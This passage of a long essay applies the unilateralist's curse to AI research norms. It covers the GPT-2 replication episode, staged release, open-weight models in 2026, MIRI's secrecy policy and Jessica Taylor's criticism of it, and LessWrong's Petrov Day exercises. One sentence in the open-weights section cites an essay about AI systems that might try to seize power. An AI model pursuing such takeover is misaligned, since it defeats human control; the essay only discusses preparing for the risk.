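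Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 but decided not to act on it, which is close to the article's "comply in action, defy in thought". Only one of the many people who wrote or spoke to him seems to have effectively made the argument that persuaded him. A vote would have given that argument the weight of one ballot. The model doesn't account for this kind of event, because its agents exchange estimates, and an agent's estimate doesn't reveal what that agent has failed to consider.

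### Argument or attention

Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about why Leahy had changed his mind. One commenter thought it was mainly because people he looked up to had noticed him and taken him seriously. The commenter suspected that the same arguments, delivered as insults on an anonymous message board, would have made him release the model out of spite. The copy had also turned out to be poor, which must have been embarrassing, and refusing to publish it on principle made for a better story.

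The post's writer replied that if status had been the deciding factor, the hour with OpenAI should have been enough. Leahy had also promised to read every response, including the rude ones, and had answered many of them.

The order of the conversations is good evidence against the simplest version of the commenter's theory, though it is weaker than it looks. Leahy told Shevlane that he greatly admired MIRI's work, so Shlegeris may have had more standing with him than OpenAI did. Both explanations can be true, since a person may need to feel respected before he considers an argument properly.

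The dispute matters because the model of the unilateralist's curse depends on people making independent errors. If researchers give up their plans whenever someone prestigious calls them, they will all repeat the mistakes of a few admired people. The commenter asked who has enough status in the community to have their arguments heard, and whether only well-funded organisations should have the best language models.

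Another commenter thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before issuing a public ultimatum. That would have been more courteous, and he could still have gone public later. But Shlegeris, who made the decisive argument, confirmed that he would not have spoken to Leahy if the plan had been private, and Leahy had no obvious reason to consult him.

### What the restraint achieved

Leahy's decision didn't keep a model like GPT-2 off the internet for long. On 20 August OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters, keeping only the largest version private. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released their own copy of the largest version, which performed nearly as well as the original. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November, and an OpenAI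 employee told Shevlane that the number of similar models already available had contributed to the release.

In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues gave two reasons for publishing their copy of GPT-2. They argued that delay could protect people only if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and two master's students with no experience of language modelling had copied it with about $50,000 worth of computing. They also thought large models were the best available tool for detecting text written by other models, so defenders needed access to them.

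The first reason resembles the argument the experts for *The Progressive* made about the hydrogen bomb. It has the same weakness, because many people had also had the chance to publish a copy and hadn't. OpenAI reported that August that it knew of more than five groups with full-scale copies, none of which had released them. If each group had independently judged that release would be harmful, their decisions not to release would have been a strong warning to the students.

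But the groups' silence was poor evidence of danger, because many developers were deferring to OpenAI. An employee of Hugging Face, a company that shares AI software, told Shevlane that it had waited because publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI. The chip company NVIDIA published the code for a model with 8.3 billion parameters but not the trained model, reportedly to avoid bad publicity. The norm that Shlegeris was defending makes this problem worse, because when developers wait out of respect, a newcomer can't tell from their waiting how dangerous the model is.

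The Brown students, Gokaslan and colleagues, tried several times to reach the OpenAI researchers behind GPT-2 and got no reply. According to Shevlane, they had asked for technical advice and had not contacted the policy team about their plans. Salesforce discussed its release with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum that includes many AI companies, but not with OpenAI. Of the three groups, only the one that publicly announced a deadline heard the case for waiting.

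### Why staged release needed coordination

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. Roughly four to seven months passed before someone with bad intentions could download a model comparable to the full GPT-2. Staged release works only while every group able to copy the model holds back. Shevlane gives several reasons why AI researchers were poorly placed to coordinate this. Nearly 500 organisations contributed papers to one major conference in 2020. More than half the papers at such conferences normally come from universities, which have little power to stop their staff from publishing. Progress comes in small steps, so most of the techniques needed for a copy are already public. Researchers also need publications for their careers, and a model that OpenAI had described as dangerous was an attractive subject for a paper.

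Large companies found it easier to withhold their models. They review papers before publication, can tell employees not to release something, and employ lawyers and policy staff who worry about the consequences. In early 2020 Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters but kept it private, and Google did the same with a chatbot.

The computing also came from very few places. Google's programme supplied it to Leahy and the Brown students, and Google supported the Salesforce team with computing. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the company wanted to show researchers how well its chips handled large models, and that the team asked the students to release theirs quietly. A single sponsor with different priorities could have done more to reduce the number of groups able to copy GPT-2 than an appeal to hundreds of laboratories.

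### The verdict five years later

By the time OpenAI published the full model, it had found little sign of the disinformation it had feared. Clark (2024), who had since left OpenAI for its competitor Anthropic, looked back on the decision in *Import AI 375*. He thought every misuse on OpenAI's list had eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and so far with less serious effects than he had expected. He concluded that people like him are poor at predicting when a danger will arrive and how severe it will be.

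He also suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led to more copies of it, because people saw OpenAI break with the field's customs and wanted to prove it wrong. Leahy's account of his own motives supports this, as does the phrase "Because You Can Too" in the full title of the Brown students' post about copying GPT-2. In the model behind the curse, an agent who keeps quiet has no effect on what the others do, but withholding GPT-2 gave some people a reason to publish and others, such as AI21, a reason to wait. Nobody can tell which effect was larger, because there is no way to see what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-2 in the ordinary way.

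Clark also estimated that training GPT-2 cost perhaps $100,000 in 2019 and about $500 in 2024, and he doubted that anyone could control a technology whose cost falls so fast. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 cost at about $20. As costs fall, more people can train and release a model of any given ability on their own. A handful of companies might agree to keep a new model private, but within a few years the agreement would have to include anyone with a few hundred dollars.

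OpenAI's own account has also changed. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that the company had described its handling of GPT-2 as an example of outsized caution, based on an old belief that powerful AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that this belief had not motivated it. He said OpenAI had released the model in steps and learned something at each one, and that many security experts had thanked the company. He objected most to the implied burden of proof, under which a company keeps releasing models unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

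Brundage was defending his own work, but he was right that a harmless outcome doesn't prove the caution was a mistake. OpenAI had to decide in February 2019, when it didn't know how people would use GPT-2, and waiting less than nine months to find out was a small sacrifice.

Leahy did not come to oppose open release. He later founded EleutherAI, a volunteer research group. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* describes the group's project to copy GPT-2's much larger successor, with Leahy speaking for the group. Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* reports his view that more people capable of valuable research should have access to AI.

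### Open weights in 2026

In 2019 a student had to copy a private model before he could publish it, but by 2026 several companies were publishing their own. A model published this way is called open-weight because anyone can download its weights, or trained parameters, and then run or modify it. Microsoft (2026), in a letter supporting the practice, concedes that the original developer cannot control weights after their release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

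Any developer that reaches a given level of ability can publish its model, and no other developer can prevent or undo this, which makes the situation unilateralist. The developer most willing to publish such a model, among those able to build it, determines when the public gets it, although the others can still be months ahead with something better.

Closed models have a short lead over open-weight ones. In *Open-weight models*, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI estimated on 29 May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference in ability was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI. The group's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

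*How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that two recent open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the programming tasks that had made closed models profitable.

One American export rule would have let the developer most willing to publish model weights largely determine which models needed a licence. *The open weight paradox* explains that the rule restricted exports of advanced model weights but exempted any that a developer had already published, as well as closed models less powerful than the most powerful open one. A more powerful open release would therefore have raised the level below which nobody needed a licence. The officials who wrote the rule defended the exemption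 for published weights by arguing that the benefits of open models currently outweighed the risks.

People who argue about open weights seldom seem to mention the curse by name, but they often disagree about what follows from it. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will not wait for Washington to settle its policy and will use whatever is available, which is increasingly Chinese. *Model Panic* thus accepts that the most willing developer determines what is available, and treats this as a reason for American companies to publish too. It also notes that China may restrict foreign access to its best models. The next most willing developer would then determine which new models are available, though models already released would remain so.

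Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that the lead is valuable because, if a dangerous kind of system appears first in a closed model, its developer has about six months to warn people and prepare before an open version exists. The essay describes this as fairly reassuring about AI systems that might try to seize power, but less so about people who would use open models for hacking or to make biological weapons. A delay is worth little unless someone uses it, as OpenAI did in 2019 for research on misuse and detection.

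AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* disputes that open models should stay behind closed ones, but accepts that open models may be impossible to withdraw if someone discovers a dangerous ability after release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions for release as models become more capable.

The curse explains only part of this situation, because it concerns well-meaning agents who misjudge the common good. A company may publish its weights to win customers or weaken a competitor, and a government may encourage publication for reasons of national power. In the earlier example of five agents, raised thresholds cut the chance of a harmful release from 57.8% to 8.0%. If one of five developers follows its own estimate instead, the chance is about 21%, so the restraint of the other four still prevents most harmful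 releases. But if the fifth will publish for commercial reasons whatever it thinks of the risk, the other four can only delay the release.

Appeals to humility and respect worked on Leahy because he wanted to do the right thing and was willing to be persuaded. Stopping a developer that has decided to publish for profit would require changing its incentives or imposing a rule. That is easiest for the newest models, which few companies can afford to train, and it becomes harder as the cost of matching them falls.

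## MIRI's policy of keeping research private by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in November 2018 that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained in *2018 update* that most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Several colleagues wrote parts of the announcement. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes the policy as applying to its research overall. MIRI had already stopped publishing most of its work when its employee Buck Shlegeris persuaded Connor Leahy to keep Leahy's copy of GPT-2 private.

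### The reasons MIRI gave

MIRI wanted to understand how to make very capable AI pursue the aims its makers intend (the alignment problem) before anybody built such a system. Its work, which it called "deconfusion", aimed to turn vague intuitions about things like optimisation into concepts precise enough to reason with. One result was logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. MIRI published it only after trying "paranoidly", in one board member's words, to make sure it wasn't dangerous.

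Soares feared that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He thought MIRI might find something like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors in a calculation without speeding it up, and which would be safe to publish. Or it might find something like probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but which researchers relied on to develop the machine learning systems that can. Soares could not tell in advance which kind of idea it would be, and thought it might take years to see where an insight led. He concluded that MIRI should be slow, perhaps very slow, to release anything.

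Soares also thought that secrecy would help people think. Many of MIRI's researchers, including him, had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. At closed retreats, where everybody knew that the discussions would stay private, researchers reported thinking more freely and discussing a wider range of ideas. Under the new policy, they could tell a colleague about an idea and worry about its dangers only if somebody wanted to publish it. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own reports about their thinking, and Soares did not compare the results of open and closed work.

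Soares's other reasons were unrelated to danger. Explaining unfinished ideas to outsiders takes time, and he thought that few outsiders benefited. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electromagnetism but could not express it formally. Most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had turned Faraday's discoveries into a few equations.

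In the announcement, Soares said he expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and raise money. Outsiders working on the same problems would also lose a collaborator. MIRI planned to work on the recruiting problem and expected to bear most of the other drawbacks in full. These drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier, but by 2018 it was not as short of money. Recruitment continued at first. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported three more research staff than at its 2017 fundraiser and thought six to eight hires by the end of 2019 most likely.

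### Whether this was an argument from the curse

Soares does not mention the unilateralist's curse in his explanation of the policy. He was not worried that MIRI might be the most optimistic of many groups that had the same result. Most of his reasons would apply even if no other group could have found that result.

He does mention other groups once, when he admits that the longer MIRI waits, the more likely another group is to find the same thing. He counts this as a drawback of secrecy, because the second group would waste time repeating MIRI's work. Someone arguing from the curse would instead count it as a reason for caution.

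The policy resembles one of the 2016 article's remedies. A researcher who must point to a specific safety benefit before publishing faces a higher threshold than one who publishes whenever the benefits seem to exceed the risks. But the threshold the article recommends depends on how many others could act and how large their mistakes tend to be, and MIRI gave no estimate of either. If nobody else was close to its results, MIRI had no need to correct for the curse.

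The ratio β from Sah and Stiglitz's work on committees explains the policy better. Suppose harmful and beneficial results are equally common, and a harmful release does ten times as much damage as a beneficial one does good. Then β is 10, and a group of five with the error rate used earlier should publish if at least four agree. Soares thought outsiders would gain little from MIRI's early results. If they gained only a twentieth as much as in the first calculation, β would rise to 200, and the group should publish only if all five agreed. His low opinion of the benefits therefore supports secrecy as much as his fear of the dangers does.

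However, a result that outsiders cannot use ought to be hard to misuse as well, which would reduce the expected damage and bring β back down. Soares could answer that the danger might emerge only after five or ten years, when somebody had built on the idea. But by then alignment researchers outside MIRI could have built on it too.

### Who had to agree

The announcement does not specify who decides whether to release a result. But according to a footnote, people in the closed retreats and rooms understood that nobody would share their ideas except perhaps after a tedious bureaucratic process and "with everyone's active support".

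This is stricter than an ordinary unanimity rule, under which an idea is released unless somebody objects. Here an idea also stays private if somebody is busy, has left, or doesn't care enough to take part. If each supporter in the earlier group of five has a one-in-ten chance of never responding, the chance of suppressing a good result rises from 57.8% to 75%.

A principle that research should obviously be public if all the researchers involved think so sounds much weaker than a unanimity rule, because it gives a sufficient condition for publishing and leaves open what happens when they disagree. That gap would hardly matter in an organisation that normally published its research. But where research is private by default, it stays private whenever the researchers disagree, unless somebody has the authority to settle the disagreement. The principle would then work as a unanimity rule, even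 though nobody had proposed giving each researcher a veto.

Requiring everyone's consent to disclose what was said in closed-door discussions is better justified by the promise of confidentiality than by the accuracy of the resulting decisions. Participants shared half-formed ideas because of that promise. If a majority could cancel it afterwards, participants would have to guard their words again, and the discussions would lose their purpose. This argument justifies a veto for someone whose unfinished idea would be disclosed. It is much weaker for finished results, and it doesn't justify a veto for people who took no part in the discussions.

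The remedies in the 2016 article, such as a majority vote, can all allow publication over someone's objection. But no rule inside MIRI, whether a vote or a veto, would stop another laboratory that reached the same result from publishing it. A strict internal rule could therefore delay MIRI's good results while other laboratories published harmful ones.

### Conjecture's written rules

Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) was an attempt to turn the general worry about information that speeds up AI into a procedure that organisations and individuals could follow. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and alignment researcher Paul Christiano were among those who commented on drafts.

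A forum reader who wanted to know how to recognise an information hazard was disappointed. They found a list of five kinds of information presumed to be hazardous, but otherwise mostly a description of a process that left the judgement to project leads and a coordinator.

On that reading, Conjecture's procedure is closer to the 2016 article's rule that the tallest person decides than to a requirement for consensus. But a project lead's position, unlike height, can affect the decision. Someone who has spent months on the work may overestimate both its value and its power, and these errors could push the decision either way. A coordinator who works across many projects has less reason to favour any one.

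Conjecture also decided not to publish machine learning models by default. Its staff said that dangerous information had been hard to handle at EleutherAI, Leahy's volunteer group, because anyone could join. A company can choose who sees an idea before deciding whether to publish it, but sharing an idea in an open community is nearly the same as publishing it.

### Judging work that nobody could see

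MIRI asked donors to pay for research that it would not show them. Soares had predicted this problem, and Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, developed it into a more serious accusation in *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021). She argues that MIRI made extraordinary claims about its importance and withheld what employees and donors needed to check them. MIRI justified this by saying the information was dangerous, but they could not check that either without seeing it. In practice, she thinks, they had to submit to the personal authority of MIRI's leaders.

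Taylor points out, however, that secrecy doesn't always prevent people from checking a claim. Mathematicians in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries kept their methods private but proved they had them by winning public contests. Taylor says that Soares and others who implied they had dangerous knowledge did not use it to win bets or arguments with skeptics.

Such a contest would have been difficult for MIRI. A mathematician who can solve cubic equations can show the answers without revealing the method, but a researcher who becomes less confused about optimisation has nothing so easy to show. Soares acknowledged that MIRI's progress was visible mostly through abstract arguments. MIRI could still have shown its work to a few outside experts and let them report on its quality, since its announcement left open the option of sharing results with selected groups.

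Taylor quotes MIRI's own assessment from 2020, when it reported "limited progress" in the research directions that had most excited its leaders and began to consider changing its strategy. This doesn't show that secrecy was the cause, because ambitious theoretical research often fails when done openly too, but it also doesn't support Soares's prediction that the policy would significantly speed up the work. People who worked at MIRI were best placed to compare the two ways of working, and they don't all agree with Soares. One researcher who still thinks some projects should be secret has written that his time there left him somewhat burned out on secrecy.

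### Taylor's account and the replies

*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) describes secrecy at MIRI before the 2018 policy, which was announced after Taylor had left. It also discusses the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely connected organisation that ran workshops on reasoning. She writes that in 2017 MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner and MIRI became very secretive. By her account, researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

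She says the restrictions went beyond technical results. When she considered writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, people discouraged her, arguing that discussing the subject openly would make advanced AI arrive sooner. She recalls being constantly encouraged to consider the harm publishing might do, but never its benefits or the harm secrecy might do.

Soares commented on the first post that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood on a few points. He remembered regular miscommunication between them before she left. For example, she had described him as saying that "we" must carry out a certain plan, but he said he had meant humanity, not MIRI, and had not been especially confident in the plan.

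In a later exchange, he gave a different history of the rule about colleagues' projects. He recalled that several researchers had wanted to do closed work and got stuck debating what should be private, even the list of people on each project. He said he had told them something like "come to me if you're having trouble" so they could get back to their research. Taylor replied that she specifically remembered hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above. She said she had complained about it and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards.

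She did revise other passages after his comments. Soares had once told her that the pieces needed to build human-level AI might already be in the published literature, and that she could try to work out how they fitted together. She took this to mean that he thought the pieces probably were there and that he perhaps knew how to combine them. He said he had only been arguing that nobody could rule it out. She added a note saying so, though she still thought her interpretation had been reasonable at the time. Another participant concluded from such corrections that any given paraphrase of hers probably misrepresented the speaker.

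Both of them recall that some projects were private even from colleagues and that researchers could go to Soares about it. They disagree about whether the leadership imposed this privacy and how widely it applied. Nobody has produced a document from 2017 that would settle the matter, and memory is less reliable than a document would be. In the online discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a participant described old exchanges with two MIRI staff, then looked up the original comments, found that they had got some important details wrong, and told readers to treat the recollections as unreliable.

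Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017 and believes that secrecy was one of many causes, because she could not talk about ideas that frightened her. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that she had left out the influence of a social circle hostile to MIRI. He later added that the man he had described as central to that circle disputed this, and that they were still working out the details. Taylor maintained that this man's influence was a small part of the cause. Forum posts can't establish why somebody became ill. Her more limited point, that people find it stressful to have a worry they may not discuss, is easier to accept. An organisation that asks for secrecy can address this by giving staff somebody to talk to in confidence.

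Readers also argued about whether to keep secrets from one's own colleagues. One thought it absurd, since the people who best understand the dangers of AI should be as productive as possible, and they need to talk to each other to do that. Another replied that armies and intelligence agencies restrict each secret to those who need it, because even trustworthy people occasionally make mistakes.

The model supports withholding results from colleagues under some conditions and discussing results with them under others. If each person who knows a harmful result might release it alone, telling fewer colleagues makes its release less likely. But if colleagues can be relied on to act only on their joint estimate, a larger group is safer. In the model, four people who average their estimates release the harmful result 2.3% of the time, and twenty almost never do. An employer can usually expect staff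 to keep to a joint decision, so MIRI had more to gain from internal discussion than a loose community would. The model leaves out accidental leaks and theft, which become more likely with every extra person who knows.

### Insularity

Taylor thinks a group that believes it has a unique role in saving the world tends to learn less from outsiders, and that this happened around MIRI. Secrecy can strengthen this tendency, because outsiders can't correct ideas they haven't seen. Secrecy also makes agreement inside the group weaker evidence that an idea is too dangerous to publish, since the members have mostly heard from the same few leaders.

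*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* is more sympathetic to MIRI's aims. It argues that one central organisation, open on the inside and closed to the outside, could let researchers share ideas while protecting them, if the best researchers all worked there. But it says MIRI had not become such an organisation. If Taylor's account is accurate, one reason may be that MIRI was not open on the inside, because its own researchers couldn't ask about one another's projects.

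Secrecy policies only partly explain the field's isolation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* cites money and access as causes. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which universities could not afford, and the developers of the best language models kept them closed. Many researchers therefore felt they had to join a company to do important work, and this would have been true even if MIRI had published all its results.

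### How much secrecy can achieve

A former Conjecture researcher objected more broadly to how alignment researchers treat information hazards. He thought they withheld many ideas they should have discussed. They imagined that a lone genius might solve alignment, or make a discovery that dooms everyone, when progress in most sciences comes from many people building on one another's work. If the machine learning experts of 2012 had kept every later advance to themselves, most of the people who have since contributed to the field could never have entered it. Researchers who make AI more powerful share their work far more freely, so strict secrecy puts alignment research, which is already behind, at a further disadvantage.

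He also doubted that a circle of trusted insiders could make up for this. They would soon have too many ideas to review, and the people prominent early in a field's history are unlikely to have most of its important insights. Albert Einstein, for example, made his first great discoveries while working in a Swiss patent office, and he could not have contributed if a few elite universities had kept theoretical physics to themselves.

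Others replied that some fields do depend on very few people. They cited Claude Shannon, who in their view developed most of information theory himself and surprised nearly everybody with it. The transistor was different, because several groups were working on the same problem and one would probably have solved it soon. A critic answered that Shannon had predecessors too, and that others would have reached the practical uses of his theory before long.

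This disagreement matters for the curse because one laboratory's secrecy is most effective when few others hold the result, which is also when the curse is weakest. If twenty laboratories hold a harmful result, as in the case of the transistor, and one decides never to publish, the chance that the result comes out falls only from 96.8% to 96.2%. If a single laboratory holds it, as perhaps with Shannon, that laboratory's silence reduces the chance from 15.9% to zero, but the curse does not arise because nobody else could publish. MIRI's policy made most sense if MIRI was far ahead of everybody else, whereas an appeal to the unilateralist's curse would have assumed that others could publish the same results.

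There are also reasons to doubt that MIRI's ideas could have sped up AI much. Critics observed that the main advances of the 2010s came largely from more computing power and data, with theory lagging behind, while MIRI had expected theoretical foundations to matter more. In 2018 Soares himself wrote that machine learning researchers weren't using MIRI's published theories. Still, nobody outside MIRI can rule out that some unpublished result could have had a larger effect.

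A more cautious participant defended the concept of an information hazard but accepted that people find it very hard to apply, because they have to guess the future course of science and get so little feedback that they can judge badly for years without noticing. Another suggestion was that a researcher with an idea that might help both safety and more dangerous AI could leave it alone until somebody else published it, and work on something else in the meantime. The researcher loses little by waiting if there is plenty of other useful work. But waiting leaves the decision to whoever is least worried, which is the problem the unilateralist's curse describes.

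### From private research to public advocacy

In the argument over Taylor's first post, somebody complained that MIRI could not decide whether it was an advocacy group or a research group. A defender replied that it was plainly a research group, since it "basically hasn't said anything for the last 4 years". MIRI soon began to speak more publicly. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed its turn toward policy and public outreach, but wondered whether people hired for their technical ability could do such different work. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers arguing that nobody should build superintelligent AI with present methods.

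In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI was not trying to influence the wider field and that its strength lay in research. The new strategy needs publicity because it aims to persuade governments to restrict AI. MIRI changed strategy because its private research had gone slowly, not because it had decided that secrecy was wrong, so the change leaves open whether any of the unpublished work was dangerous.

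Donors still have to take some things on trust. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, someone replying on MIRI's behalf conceded that MIRI could offer few comparisons to help outsiders evaluate its future projects, because it intended to try things it had never done before. The commenter suggested that people could at least judge how well MIRI had handled the book and its publicity, which had also been new to the organization.

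## LessWrong's Petrov Day button and the dispute over vetoing posts

The people who run LessWrong have tried to practise restraint as well as discuss it. Every 26 September the forum marks Petrov Day, named after Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet army. On that date in 1983, a satellite warning system showed five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union, and Petrov's job was to report an attack. *Petrov Day, nuclear risk, and related discussions* (2023) recounts that he waited for corroborating evidence instead, apparently because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. He correctly called the warning a false alarm.

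The exercise began at private celebrations. *Petrov Day* (Arnold, 2016) describes gatherings with a button that ended the party if anybody pressed it. Some groups paired up, and each had a button that ended the other's party after a two-minute countdown, leaving time to retaliate. In 2019 LessWrong's staff built a version for the whole site. They emailed selected users codes, any one of which could take down the front page for 24 hours, and asked them to practise "the virtue of not taking unilateralist action".

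### The exercise from year to year

The rules changed almost every year. In the table, "karma" is the score that users earn when others vote for their posts and comments.

| Year | Who had access | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 125 selected users | Any one code took down the front page | It stayed up |
| 2020 | 270 selected users | The same, with personal codes so that everyone would learn who had done it | One user took it down after receiving a false message |
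| 2021 | 100 selected users from LessWrong and 100 from the EA Forum | Each group could take down the other forum's home page | Both stayed up |
| 2022 | Users with enough karma, apparently more of them as the day went on | Apparently anonymous | The page went down, apparently more than once |
| 2023 | Many users, by private message | They voted on the day's most important virtue, then some could override the vote by clicking a link | Several people clicked |
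| 2024 | Ten "generals", in a game that over 300 people joined | Each general could launch an attack on the other side | Nobody launched |

In 2019 none of the 125 code-holders used a code. But *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019) reports that 102 logged-in users pressed the button, which asked for a code, and that 18 of them entered something. Eleven of those 18 accounts had no karma, and a few seem to have existed only for this purpose. Others entered a code before finding out what the button did.

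The following year's failure came from a trick. *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (Pace, 2020) had announced the exercise on behalf of the organisers. At 11:26 one code-holder, Chris Leong, received a private message from an account called "petrov_day_admin_account". The message said that he belonged to a smaller group of 30, and that the site would go down unless at least five of them entered their codes within half an hour. He entered his code about seven minutes later. Another user got a similar message but didn't read it until more than six hours later, and he didn't suspect a trick either.

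Chris_Leong (2020), in *On Destroying the World*, explained that he had thought the exercise was a bit of fun and that, with 270 people holding codes, somebody was almost certain to take the site down. Under the model, each member of a large group should be more careful because the group is large. But a person who expects others to act anyway may feel that his own choice hardly matters.

The 2022 result is harder to interpret. One participant concluded from the timing that, unless there was another bug, at least one person with no karma and one with 200 or more had pressed the button. Someone with more karma could also have waited to press it, to throw suspicion on newer users.

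In 2023 the organisers offered people a choice that was closer to a real unilateralist situation. Arnold (2024), in *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective*, describes how users chose among four virtues, including avoiding actions that make the destruction of civilisation more likely and resisting social pressure. The organisers then told some of them that their virtue was in the minority, but that they could impose it on the next year's event by clicking a link. These people sincerely disagreed about what the day should celebrate, and any of them could overrule the vote. The first person to click favoured avoiding destruction, which had actually won the vote. Because the organisers were in a hurry, they had told its supporters otherwise.

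In the 2024 game, a successful launch could earn karma, so players had a reason to attack. Each side had five generals, any of whom could launch alone. Two other players had Petrov's job of reading unreliable missile reports once an hour and deciding what to tell their generals. If each general had misjudged the situation 15.9% of the time, the error rate used earlier, somebody would have launched 82% of the time. Nobody launched, and conversation seems to have helped. The generals promised in a public channel to tell the other side if anyone fired, and one of the two Petrovs said the game was essentially over after that. From then on, he reported "All Clear" however many missiles his screen showed.

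The same player had nearly caused a false alarm earlier. While an unrelated bug had the site offline, the player asked a moderator to report incoming missiles if the number passed a certain threshold. The organisers later calculated that this instruction had about a 40% chance of producing a false report. They had already decided to skip that hour, without knowing about the instruction.

The 2024 game seems to be the latest exercise with published results. People still hold ceremonies, and *a new version of the petrov day booklet* (2026) updates the readings for a ceremony to mention the expiry of the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia.

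### What a quiet button can show

The organisers issued 595 sets of codes in the first three years, and only one person used his. The 2019 result alone is weak evidence of restraint, because if every code-holder had a 1% chance of pressing the button, a group of 125 would still leave it alone 28% of the time. A group of 270 would do so 7% of the time.

Some code-holders also never faced a decision because they did not see the email in time. One found the 2019 email in a spam folder after the deadline. Ruby (2021), in *Petrov Day Retrospective*, reports that only 70 of the 100 EA Forum recipients and 30 of the 100 LessWrong recipients opened the email on the day. Ruby, who organised the 2021 event, hoped the community could one day say that 1,000 people had held the codes and done nothing. For an even chance that none of the 1,000 pressed the button, each could have at most about a 0.07% chance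 of pressing it, a tenth of the figure in Lewis's example of 100 scientists and horsepox.

The code-holders also had strong personal reasons not to take the site down. The organisers had promised to name anyone who did, and Ruby conceded that doing so could affect a person's job prospects. One recipient in 2021 found it extremely easy not to press the button for this reason, and so didn't feel that abstaining had shown trustworthiness. In the year when the button appeared to be anonymous, people pressed it. But many more people could press it that year, and the organisers had not picked them individually, so the result doesn't show how much the threat of being named had mattered.

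After the 2020 failure, the organisers valued the lost day at about $3,000, and Ruby later gave a minimum of $2,700, based on what the site would cost to run at market salaries. Some users said they would barely notice a day without the front page, and one had enjoyed the outage more than an ordinary visit. It is hard to predict from an exercise with such low stakes how the same people would handle a dangerous virus. For that reason, a participant in the 2019 discussion worried that success might create a false sense of security.

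One commenter raised the more basic objection that the exercise leaves out the disagreement that causes the curse. The email told people that pressing the button was wrong, so anyone who pressed it would be a troll rather than a well-meaning person with a mistaken estimate of its value. The commenter suggested a real dilemma, in which pressing the button would take the site down but the organisers would give $10,000 to a charity of the presser's choice and keep the presser's name secret.

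A similar case had arisen during the 2019 event, when a code-holder named Jeff Kaufman offered to take the site down in return for donations to a malaria charity. The discussion came to centre on a sum of $1,672. One person thought the trade very unlikely to be worthwhile below $10,000, while another put the break-even point between $500 and $20,000. They all wanted to do good but disagreed about which choice would do more. After two other code-holders objected, Kaufman withdrew the offer unless somebody could arrange a broader poll.

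Kaufman followed the 2016 article's recommendation by announcing his plan and listening. It is less clear that the discussion ended the right way. If the trade had been worth making and each of the 125 code-holders had judged it with the usual error rate, about 20 of them would still have thought it a bad idea. Two objections are therefore weak evidence against the trade unless one knows how many people read the offer and had no objection. One participant said the group seemed to be following a rule of never acting alone when the benefit was disputed, and warned that this would systematically favour inaction. Another proposed a vote, at least in principle, and would have accepted the trade if half were in favour, but nobody held one before the day ended.

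One defender of the exercise answered the worry about realism by saying they knew of individuals and organisations in these communities that had repeatedly gone ahead with plans after others warned them of harm, and that even a minimal display of restraint was a useful example. Some LessWrong users might also hold powerful positions in government or AI within a decade, and the exercise might help them recognise a similar choice when they face one. Nobody has followed the participants to find out whether it does.

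### Petrov's disobedience

Petrov is an odd person to honour with an exercise in not acting alone, because he broke with procedure on his own judgement. Critics made this point in the first year and repeated it afterwards. One commented on Ruby's retrospective that the ritual shows people under social pressure who "fall in line and do what they are told". Petrov risked punishment by refusing to do what his superiors expected, whereas the code-holders risked it only if they pressed the button.

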